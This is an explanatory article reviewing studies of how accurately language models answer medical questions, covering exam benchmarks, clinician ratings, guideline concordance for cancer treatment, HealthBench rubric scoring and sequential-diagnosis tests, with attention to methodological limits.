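# The accuracy of language models' answers to medical questions

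## How medical answers are tested: exam scores and clinician review of Med-PaLM

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It repeatedly computes which word fragment is likely to come next and adds one to the passage. A chatbot is an LLM that people can converse with. The training text usually includes a good deal of medicine, so an LLM can answer medical questions even if nobody built it to. Researchers have tested the accuracy of those answers since late 2022, and their results seem to conflict. LLMs have passed exams in the style of the American medical licensing test, and physicians have preferred their answers to those of other physicians, but LLMs have also recommended the wrong treatment for cancer.

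Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured accuracy, because the same model can look excellent under one method and mediocre under another. Designing such a study involves four choices. The first is whether to use questions from examiners, patients or doctors. The second is the reference standard against which answers are judged, which may be an exam key, a guideline or the judgement of a panel of clinicians. The third is who or what does the judging. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer, but free text needs a clinician, a lay reader or, more recently, a second LLM. The fourth is what to count, which may be correct choices, incorrect content (anything that is wrong or should not be there), omissions (anything important left out), possible harm, or which of two answers a reader prefers.

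### The exam questions

Google's study of its model Med-PaLM used both exam questions and clinicians' judgement, which gave different impressions of the model. The study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in *Nature* in July 2023. It introduced MultiMedQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that combines seven collections of questions, all in English.

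Four of the datasets are multiple choice. MedQA has questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, with 1,273 in its test set. The questions in MedMCQA come from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA pairs the abstract of a research paper with a question whose answer is yes, no or maybe. The fourth is a selection of medical and biological topics from MMLU, a general collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

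The remaining three datasets contain questions from the public, without answer choices. LiveQA consists of questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA consists of questions about drugs. The team built HealthSearchQA itself from 3,173 questions that a search engine displayed to people who typed in a condition or its symptoms. One example is "Is blood in phlegm serious?"

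A typical MedQA question describes a patient in a few sentences, say a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur, and lists four or five possible causes. The model picks one, a program compares it with the exam key, and the score is the share of answers that match. Nobody reads the model's explanation, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning earns full marks. Random guessing would score 25% on the four-option version.

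Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose Google model, scored 67.6% on the four-option version of MedQA, where the best earlier result was 50.3%, and 62.0% on the harder five-option version. For each question, the researchers had the model write out 11 separate lines of reasoning and took the most common final choice. This method, called self-consistency, added more than 7 points on MedQA. In a run with 41 attempts per question, accuracy rose to 82.5% when the researchers excluded the 45% of questions on which the attempts agreed least. They also searched the training text for the exam questions and found minimal overlap, so memorisation alone probably does not explain the result.

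The 67.6% score belongs to Flan-PaLM, not Med-PaLM, which Google made later for a different purpose. The score is easy to misattribute. Even the abstract of Google's follow-up paper calls Med-PaLM the first model to exceed a passing score, although the paper's results table lists 67.6% under Flan-PaLM.

### From Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM

Flan-PaLM did poorly at answering the public's medical questions in free text. Clinicians judged only 61.9% of its answers to agree with the scientific consensus. Singhal and colleagues wanted to train the model further on good medical answers, but answers written by clinicians were scarce, and the model's 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) made full retraining very expensive. So they left the parameters unchanged and trained a small addition to the model, using a method they called instruction prompt tuning.

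An LLM first converts each fragment of text into a list of *e* numbers. The researchers made a "soft prompt", a block of *p* such lists filled with random numbers, and placed it before the written prompt, which contained instructions, worked examples and the question. The soft prompt doesn't correspond to any words, but the model processes it as if it were text.

Next came the examples. Five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote answers to questions drawn at random from the three public collections. They threw out the questions for which they felt they could not write an ideal answer, for instance because nobody knows the answer, and 65 examples remained. Training then adjusted the *p* × *e* numbers of the soft prompt, and nothing else, to make this quantity small:

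L(S) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | S, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here S is the soft prompt, x is the written prompt including the question, and yₜ is the t-th fragment of the clinician's answer. L is small when the model assigns high probability to the clinician's answer. Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with the trained soft prompt placed before the written prompt.

Sixty-five examples are too few to teach a model much medicine, but they can show it what a good answer covers and in how much detail. Consistent with this, a preliminary comparison of the two models on the exam questions suggested that the tuning had not affected the underlying clinical knowledge.

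### What the clinicians found

For the review, the team drew 140 questions from the public collections: 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. None were among the 65 examples. One panel of clinicians wrote answers to all 140. A different panel of nine clinicians in the US, the UK and India rated those answers alongside the ones from Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, without knowing whether a human or a model had written them. Each answer was rated by one clinician and, for helpfulness, by one of five people in India without medical training.

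Clinicians judged whether an answer agreed with the consensus or opposed it, or whether no consensus existed. They also estimated how severe and how likely the harm might be if somebody acted on the answer. The figures below come from the *Nature* text and differ somewhat from those in earlier versions.

| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
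| Omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contain incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM matched the clinicians on consensus and harm, but raters flagged about 26 of its 140 answers for incorrect content, compared with two of the clinicians' answers. A model can match clinicians on consensus and still do much worse on content because an answer can be mostly right yet contain one incorrect sentence, and the raters marked any such sentence. Even if every answer rated as possibly harmful also had incorrect content, the raters saw no risk of harm in about two thirds of the answers with incorrect content.

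The tuning cut omissions by two thirds and did nothing for incorrect content. Singhal and colleagues offer a tentative explanation: the 65 examples taught the model to write more detailed answers, and a longer answer leaves out less but has more places to go wrong. A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each statement in an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. An answer with five statements then has a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with ten has an 18% chance. The model has become no less reliable about any single fact, yet the share of answers with an error has nearly doubled. (These numbers are invented for illustration; the study did not count errors per statement.)

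The rise from 16.1% to 18.7% is too small to rely on. It amounts to about four answers in 140, and a second rater might well have judged four answers differently. It is safer to conclude that incorrect content did not fall.

Answer length also doesn't explain the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians. Google later reported that the median answer to the same 140 questions was 565.5 characters long for Med-PaLM and 337.5 for physicians. Med-PaLM's answers were about 1.7 times as long, but raters had found incorrect content in them 13 times as often. The clinicians were better at choosing what to include, since their shorter answers still left out slightly less of the important information.

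Only one rater judged each answer, so we can't tell how much of a difference in ratings comes from the answers and how much from a strict or lenient rater. The authors describe their harm ratings as subjective estimates. All of them worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet, except one at the National Library of Medicine, and Alphabet paid for the study.

### Med-PaLM 2

Google announced Med-PaLM's successor, Med-PaLM 2, in March 2023. The full paper, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The researchers started from a newer base model, PaLM 2, and this time adjusted the model's own parameters, using the training portions of five MultiMedQA collections, including MedQA. Unlike Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 had therefore been trained on questions of the same type as the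 exam.

The paper's headline score of 86.5% on MedQA comes from a variant trained only on MedQA and not prepared for the public's questions. The main model, whose free-text answers physicians judged, scored 85.4%. The difference is small, but the best exam score and the best physician ratings belong to different models, as they did in the first study. The 85.4% also took a lot of computation. For each question, the model produced 11 lines of reasoning and used all of them to write a revised answer 33 times. The most common choice became its final answer.

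The team changed its method for evaluating free-text answers. When physicians rated answers to the original 140 questions one at a time, their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between Med-PaLM 2, Med-PaLM and other physicians. The team attributed this to having too few questions. This casts some doubt on the 2023 table, because a sample too small to distinguish Med-PaLM from its much stronger successor is also too small to establish that Med-PaLM was as safe as a clinician.

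The researchers then showed raters pairs of answers, side by side, to 1,066 questions. Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria, including reading comprehension, omissions and risk of harm. On agreement with medical consensus, they chose the model's answer 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers did better on the remaining criterion, inaccurate or irrelevant information. The first study had found the same trade-off, and it persisted despite a new base model and a new round of training. Med-PaLM 2's answers were again longer, with a median of 794 characters on the original 140 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that some raters may have preferred longer answers regardless of accuracy.

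The team also wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers, on subjects such as drug use, suicide and medical misinformation. Raters judged that 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to these questions carried a low risk of harm, up from 79.4% for Med-PaLM.

A pilot tested Med-PaLM 2 on 20 harder questions, which specialist physicians had sent to a consultation service at Stanford Medicine while treating patients. The model could search the web for this test. It drafted an answer, split the draft into separate claims, looked up sources for each claim, summarised them, and wrote a final answer from the summaries without seeing the draft again. Specialists preferred the final answer to a generalist physician's answer 65% of the time, while generalists had no clear preference between the two. Both groups preferred a specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. The sample was small, and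 the pilot found no substantial difference in harm between the three sources.

### Taking away the answer options

By the spring of 2023, the best models' MedQA scores were mostly too close to rank them. GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4, had scored 86.1%, well within the margin of error of Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%. It was also unclear how much the exam format raised the scores. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so a model can find it by ruling out the others. The patient description also helps, because the question's writer has already chosen which findings are worth mentioning.

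*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Microsoft that gives no answer options and reveals findings only on request. The benchmark uses 304 consecutive case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which tend to puzzle even experienced doctors. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The model or physician taking the test can then ask a question, order a specific test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

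Two further LLMs run the exercise. One, the "gatekeeper", has the full case report and releases only what a real clinician would learn from the question asked or test ordered. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. Many people taking the test asked for results that the published case did not contain. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that these were not available, which hinted that the request would not help with the diagnosis, so the researchers had it make up a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

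The other LLM, the "judge", compares the final diagnosis with the published one using a scoring guide written by physicians. It gives a score from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. A 4 means the core disease is right and the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. In a sample of 112 diagnoses, its assessments differed from those of human physicians in five cases, and in four of those the physicians thought it had been too strict.

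In the 2025 version of Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, one LLM plays five doctors in turn. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests to distinguish between them, the third argues against the most likely disease, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little use, and the fifth checks the work for consistency. They debate before each step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this step-by-step approach with existing medical AI models, which typically take in all the symptoms and results at once.

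*Science* published the finished study in October 2026. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the *New England Journal* cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The second set is more relevant to ordinary care, and the gap there is narrower but still wide.

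These results largely settle the concern that models rely on answer options to eliminate wrong answers, at least for recent models, because the system named the disease in 83% of very hard cases without any options. Most of this accuracy comes from the underlying LLM. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives 78.9% on the hard cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 working alone from a short prompt, so the panel of simulated doctors added only about four points. The panel added much more with the newer GPT-5.5, raising the score from 72% to almost 87%. It made little difference on the emergency cases with either model.

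The comparison with physicians is limited because the doctors in the study were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally send cases this unusual to specialists or a team. The study also tested only diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether patients would receive better treatment.

The simulation also makes diagnosis easier because every well-put question gets an accurate reply, in clinical language, from someone else's completed file. Real patients forget things, misjudge what matters and describe symptoms in their own words. In trials with members of the public, models with high exam scores have helped people much less than those scores would suggest. Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while also receiving their usual care. Researchers will compare its assessments with those that the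 physicians reach independently.

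## Clinicians' ratings of chatbot and physician answers

The best-known comparison of a chatbot with physicians, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used questions that members of the public had posted on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. The forum's moderators verify the credentials of health professionals who answer.

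The researchers randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with a question and a verified physician's reply. On December 22 and 23, they pasted the full text of each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the answer. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, so the physicians could not have used it to write their replies.

Four physicians and a nurse practitioner rated the answers. Three of them judged the answers to each question, making 585 evaluations in all. As in the Med-PaLM review, the raters were not told who had written each answer. They saw the two answers in random order, after the researchers had removed revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Each rater chose the better answer, then scored both for quality of information and for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the three raters' scores.

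| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by the rater | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean quality, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy, out of 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |

### How much length explains

ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the physicians. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer, although the questions averaged 180 words. A longer answer has more room for explanation and sympathy, so Ayers and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT's lead depended on the short replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations against physician replies longer than the median, and in 62.0% against the longest quarter. They also still rated ChatGPT higher on quality and empathy.

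This check is weaker than it sounds, because the "longest quarter" of physicians' replies were long only by the forum's standards. The shortest of them had about 62 words, and the study's published averages imply that their mean was at most about 175 words, and probably much less. ChatGPT's answers were therefore still longer on average, and its lead in the ratings shrank as the difference in length narrowed. This trend doesn't prove that raters rewarded length for its own sake, since the physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care.

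All five raters had coauthored the study, which could also have biased their ratings. Despite the blinding, they may have been able to guess who wrote an answer, because a reply like "Not an emergency" looks like a busy doctor's and four tidy paragraphs look like a chatbot's. The researchers had not validated the two rating scales beforehand.

### Preference is not accuracy

None of the figures in the table measures accuracy directly. Raters could consider errors when they judged quality or picked the better answer, but unlike the clinicians who reviewed Med-PaLM's answers, they did not record incorrect content separately.

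In one published example, a person who had run into a metal bar and had a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs, including vomiting, confusion and neck stiffness, and advised rushing to the emergency room if any developed within 24 hours. ChatGPT recommended an examination in any case. It explained that concussion symptoms can take hours or days to appear, listed warning signs and suggested rest in the meantime. The physician's answer scored 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's scored 4.33, yet all three raters preferred ChatGPT's.

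With three raters, those averages correspond to totals of 14 and 13 points, a difference too small to show that the physician's information was better. But at least one rater gave the physician the higher quality score and still chose ChatGPT, probably because of empathy, where ChatGPT led by 4.67 to 2.33. The answers also differed in their advice to the person asking, who already had a headache and a sore neck. One in effect advised watching for certain signs, and the other advised being examined regardless. The raters' preference can't establish which advice was medically right.

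In one case, two of the three raters preferred the physician's answer even though ChatGPT's scored higher on both quality and empathy. The question came from a person with a cough that had lasted three to four weeks. The physician replied briefly, suggesting a decongestant and raising the possibility of mild asthma. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a doctor if the cough persisted. The two raters may have preferred the physician's answer because it offered a specific explanation.

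Patients' electronic messages to their doctors had increased 1.6-fold during the pandemic, and each added 2.3 minutes of work. Despite the 78.6% preference for the chatbot's answers, Ayers and colleagues proposed only that chatbots draft replies for clinicians to edit, and they called for randomised trials of this arrangement. "The ultimate solution isn't throwing your doctor out altogether," Poliak said in UC San Diego's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. An occasional error matters less in a draft if the clinician catches it, but the study did not test whether clinicians would.

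The researchers also acknowledged that physicians who know a patient may answer differently from physicians on a forum. The 27.2% of replies rated below acceptable quality came from unpaid volunteers writing to strangers, so the figure does not measure the failure rate of ordinary doctors.

### A repeat with cancer questions

A Canadian team soon addressed two of the gaps, length and accuracy. For *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), Chen, Parsa and colleagues took 200 cancer questions and physicians' replies from the same forum. (A different Chen team tested chatbots against cancer treatment guidelines.) In May 2023 they put the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, instructing them to keep to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. Six cancer and palliative care specialists, again coauthors,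 rated the answers blind, with three rating each one. They scored medical accuracy separately, as one component of quality.

| Mean score out of 5 | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Mean length in words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |

Claude's answers often exceeded the word limit, so its scores can't be used to isolate the effect of length. GPT-4's answers were not significantly longer than the physicians' but still scored higher on every measure, so length can't explain all of the chatbots' advantage in the ratings.

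The results for GPT-3.5 suggest that length accounted for some of the chatbot's lead in the first study. Its lead in quality was 0.25 points here, compared with 0.87 in the first study, and its lead in accuracy was not statistically significant. The two studies used different raters and questions, so the leads in quality are only roughly comparable. The accuracy scores were specialists' impressions, on a scale where 3 means acceptable and 4 means good. Readers can't tell from an average of 3.57 how many answers contained a dangerous mistake.

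### Counting unsafe answers

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) counted such mistakes in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They assembled 222 questions in which people ask for advice on internal medicine, women's health and children's health. They took 91 from HealthSearchQA, which Google built for Med-PaLM, and gathered the rest from a search engine in the same way. In late 2024 they typed each question into the public websites of four chatbots, with no further instructions.

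Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They rated an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write, and they tagged the reason. They used the tag "unsafe" if any part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of problematic answers, at 21.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at 27.5%, GPT-4o at 31.5% and Meta's Llama 3 models at 43.2%. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answer to a question about getting mucus out of a child's throat suggested water, soup or herbal tea without mentioning age, although water can kill a young infant. Gemini's answer to a mother with herpes said she could bottle-feed milk expressed from the affected breast. That milk can pass on an infection that is often fatal to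 babies.

These results are much worse than those of the first study, where raters found only 2.6% of answers from a much older model less than acceptable. The questions account for part of the difference. People on Reddit described their situation in 180 words on average, whereas a typical question here was "How do I get rid of my headache?" The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information that affected the advice. When a pregnant woman asked what to do about bleeding, the physician found all four answers problematic, because the right response depends on how far along the pregnancy is. The standard was also stricter. One harmful sentence made an answer unsafe however good the rest was, and there was no hurried forum reply beside it to make it look better.

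Draelos and colleagues suspect that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, partly because physicians know their patients, but the study collected no physician-written answers for comparison. As in the Med-PaLM review, only one physician judged each answer. The researchers applied the 5% rate to 43 million questions and estimated that chatbots could be giving over two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. This estimate is shaky because they had chosen to test requests for advice as the type of question most likely to produce unsafe answers. All four models are now about two years old.

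### HealthBench

Developers have often replaced a model by the time physician panels like these finish rating it. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, physicians wrote down in advance what a good answer needs, and a model grades answers against those criteria. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail.

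For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric listing the criteria that earn or lose an answer points. The 262 physicians came from 60 countries, and their rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total. A criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound. GPT-4.1 is used to check whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points divided by the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

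Suppose that a parent asks how to bring down a fever in a six-week-old baby, and the rubric looks like this (the example is invented):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the baby needs emergency care now | +10 |
| Asks about other symptoms | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Suggests giving the baby water | −8 |

The maximum score is 18 points, because penalties don't count towards it. An answer that tells the family in plain language to go to hospital, but also suggests water, earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points, or 28%. Without the suggestion of water, it would earn 13 points, or 72%.

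Now suppose the answer recommends aspirin instead of water. Aspirin is dangerous for babies, but the rubric doesn't mention it, so the answer still gets 72%. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench for this, arguing that there are endless ways to give bad advice and the benchmark penalises only those that a physician thought to list. A high score is therefore good evidence that an answer includes what it should, but weaker evidence that it contains nothing harmful.

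GPT-4.1's marking seems about as reliable as a physician's. It agreed with physicians roughly as often as they agreed with each other, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This agreement is only about whether an answer meets a given criterion, not whether the physicians chose the right criteria.

Physicians also wrote answers, and those written without a model's help scored lowest. Physicians improved the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, which supports Ayers and colleagues' case for having models draft answers for clinicians to edit. Editing did not raise the scores of answers from April 2025 models.

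A model may answer a question well once and badly the next time, so its average score doesn't show how bad its worst answers are. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

### The scores of 2026 models

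Rubric scores, like human readers' ratings, are affected by length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now corrects its scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and on HealthBench every further 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, while shorter answers gain points. The corrected scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

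| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 51.4 | 22.9 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 55.0 | 31.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

An answer can lose points for missing a minor detail, so a score of 58.3 doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. There may also be little room for improvement. In earlier figures from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 and o3, a model from 2025, scored 59.8. Astra scored 56.9 before the length correction, so progress on the original benchmark has stalled. OpenAI believes that the best models are approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which the remaining differences in scores reflect the marking more than the answers. It recommends the Professional version, where scores are still rising quickly.

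The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on that version. Astra scored far higher, at 64.7. However, the test is unusually hard, and its scores don't describe routine work. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models.

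OpenAI ran a newer comparison similar to that of Ayers and colleagues, described in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy, and found that they missed fewer warning signs. This is better evidence than the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, because the physicians had time to do their best and the panel judged accuracy separately.

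GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, below the physicians' 43.7, although it did better than physicians in another of OpenAI's tests. Both results can be right, because that test used representative conversations, while HealthBench Professional used clinicians' tasks chosen for their difficulty.

OpenAI built HealthBench, supplies the model that grades the answers, and sells some of the models being tested. The company says a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries helps shape ChatGPT's health answers, and this is apparently the same network that wrote the HealthBench rubrics. OpenAI's models may therefore have learned what these physicians reward, while physicians writing unaided answers have had no such training. HealthBench is public, so other researchers can check the scores by rerunning the test, but that would not remove any such advantage.

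## Checking treatment advice against guidelines and expert panels

A treatment guideline is a stricter standard than a reader's preference, because specialists decide which treatments are acceptable before a chatbot answers. Doctors and insurers in American cancer care commonly rely on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres. The guidelines list the treatments a doctor may reasonably choose for each type and stage of cancer.

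Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, tested GPT-3.5 against the NCCN guidelines. They wrote 26 short descriptions of breast, lung and prostate cancer, some of which gave the extent of the disease, and put each into four differently worded questions, for a total of 104 prompts. The model's training text ended in September 2021, so they judged its answers against the 2021 guidelines to avoid penalizing it for missing later treatments.

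Three of four oncologists scored each answer, and the majority decided the score. If all three disagreed, the fourth decided. An answer counted as concordant, meaning in agreement with the guideline, if NCCN allows the treatments that the answer recommended, even if it did not list every option.

GPT-3.5 recommended at least one treatment in 102 of the 104 answers. All 102 included a concordant treatment, but 35 (34.3%) also included a nonconcordant one. (The paper's tables count 101 answers with a recommendation, which barely changes the percentage.) A nonconcordant treatment could be partly right. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *ChatGPT Shows Limited Ability to Recommend Guidelines-Based Cancer Treatments* (2023) gives the example of recommending surgery alone for a locally advanced breast cancer that also needs another kind of treatment.

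Thirteen of the 104 answers (12.5%) contained a hallucinated treatment, meaning one that is not part of any treatment the guideline recommends. Most of these were targeted drugs, immunotherapy, or local treatment for advanced cancer. The oncologists also checked the newest guidelines, but none of the hallucinated treatments had been added. These errors could be especially harmful because some suggested that incurable cancer could be cured.

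### Wrong answers and wrong treatments

The oncologists counted answers, not individual treatments. If an answer lists five treatments and one is wrong, the whole answer counts towards the 34.3%. The paper's discussion section, however, describes the result as a share of treatments: "one-third of treatments recommended by the chatbot were at least partially nonconcordant". Chen and colleagues did not publish the total number of treatments, so readers cannot calculate from the paper what share was wrong.

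The share of drugs that are wrong can be much lower than the share of answers that contain an error. Schulte (2023), in *Capacity of ChatGPT to Identify Guideline-Based Treatments for Advanced Solid Tumors*, asked ChatGPT, also running on GPT-3.5, for drugs to treat 51 advanced cancers. It named 5.8 drugs per answer on average, and 77% of them were in the NCCN guidelines for that cancer. But 36 of the 51 answers, about 70%, included at least one drug that was not in the guidelines. A patient who reads the whole list needs to know the error rate per answer, because nothing in the list marks which drug is wrong.

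The 34.3% is also less precise than a sample of 102 answers would suggest, because the answers came from only 26 diagnoses, and a model that gets a cancer wrong under one wording is more likely to get it wrong under another. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 44%. If all four wordings always produced the same result, the study would have only 26 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 19% to 53%. The right interval lies somewhere between these two.

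### The wording of the question

The four wordings produced noticeably different results, shown here as the number of answers out of 26.

| Question | Some treatments nonconcordant | Hallucinated treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What is a recommended treatment for [diagnosis] according to NCCN? | 5 | 1 |
| What is a recommended treatment for [diagnosis]? | 11 | 3 |
| How do you treat [diagnosis]? | 11 | 3 |
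| What is the treatment for [diagnosis]? | 8 | 6 |

Naming NCCN seems to have helped, plausibly because the oncologists were checking answers against NCCN guidelines, but patients are unlikely to mention NCCN in their questions. The evidence for the effect is modest because, with samples this small, a gap like the one between 5 of 26 and 30 of 78 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Only nine of the 26 diagnoses received the same scores for all four wordings on every question the oncologists answered. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because a chatbot normally picks each word fragment partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Separating the effect of chance from that of wording would have required running each prompt several times, and the study reports one answer per prompt.

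### When the oncologists disagree

All three oncologists agreed on 322 of 520 scores, or 61.9%. They disagreed mostly when an answer was unclear, for instance when it listed several treatments without specifying which to combine. They may also have interpreted the guidelines differently.

This weakens the reference standard. The guideline is a fixed text, but specialists have to judge whether a vague answer matches it, and they disagreed on nearly four scores in ten. The final score is therefore a majority opinion. Another group of oncologists could have reached a figure well away from 34.3% without making a mistake, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that variation. The voting also left a small inconsistency in the results. By majority, 69 answers should have skipped the follow-up question about partly concordant answers, but the majority marked it "not applicable" for 70.

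The disagreement also counts against the answers, because if three oncologists can't agree on what a chatbot has recommended, a patient has little chance of working it out.

### What published studies leave out

Chen and colleagues at least named their reference standard and the exact model, GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, but most early studies did neither. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies found in an October 2023 search. Only one fully described the model version, and another 59 reported only whether ChatGPT was running on 3.5 or 4. About a third did not share the full text of their prompts, and only 54 gave the date the questions were asked.

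In 89 of the studies (65%), the investigators judged the answers by their own opinion, without citing any source. Only 21 used clinical guidelines, and only 16 reported any blinding. When two of these studies conflict, readers often can't tell whether the difference comes from the models, the questions, or just the investigators.

The review was meant to inform a reporting guideline, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice to parents about vitamin D, says researchers following CHART should report the model's identity, how they developed and entered the prompts, the reference standard, and any potentially harmful answers. It also notes that the same chatbot name can refer to different models over time. Some researchers now follow CHART. For example, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability,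 and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of answers about vegetarian and vegan diets, records the access route, date and location of its queries. Better reporting helps readers recognize a weak reference standard, though it doesn't correct the weakness.

### Newer models and tumour boards

Chen and colleagues gave the model only a few words of diagnosis. Most newer tests of cancer advice use real patients' records and compare the model's recommendation with that of a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a plan. This is closer to practice, but the board chooses one treatment where a guideline may allow several, so a model can disagree with the board and still recommend something acceptable.

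Small samples have made the results erratic. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, lists four studies that compared GPT-3.5's advice with experts' decisions on breast cancer. Agreement ranged from 16% to 83%. No study had more than 20 cases, and not all scored agreement the same way. Since the model was nominally the same, most of the variation must come from the cases and the scoring.

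A larger test shows how misleading a single run can be. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested four models on 107 cases of liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancer, running each model through the full set four times.

| Agreement with the tumour board | First run | Mean of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 64.3% |
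| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 59.3% |

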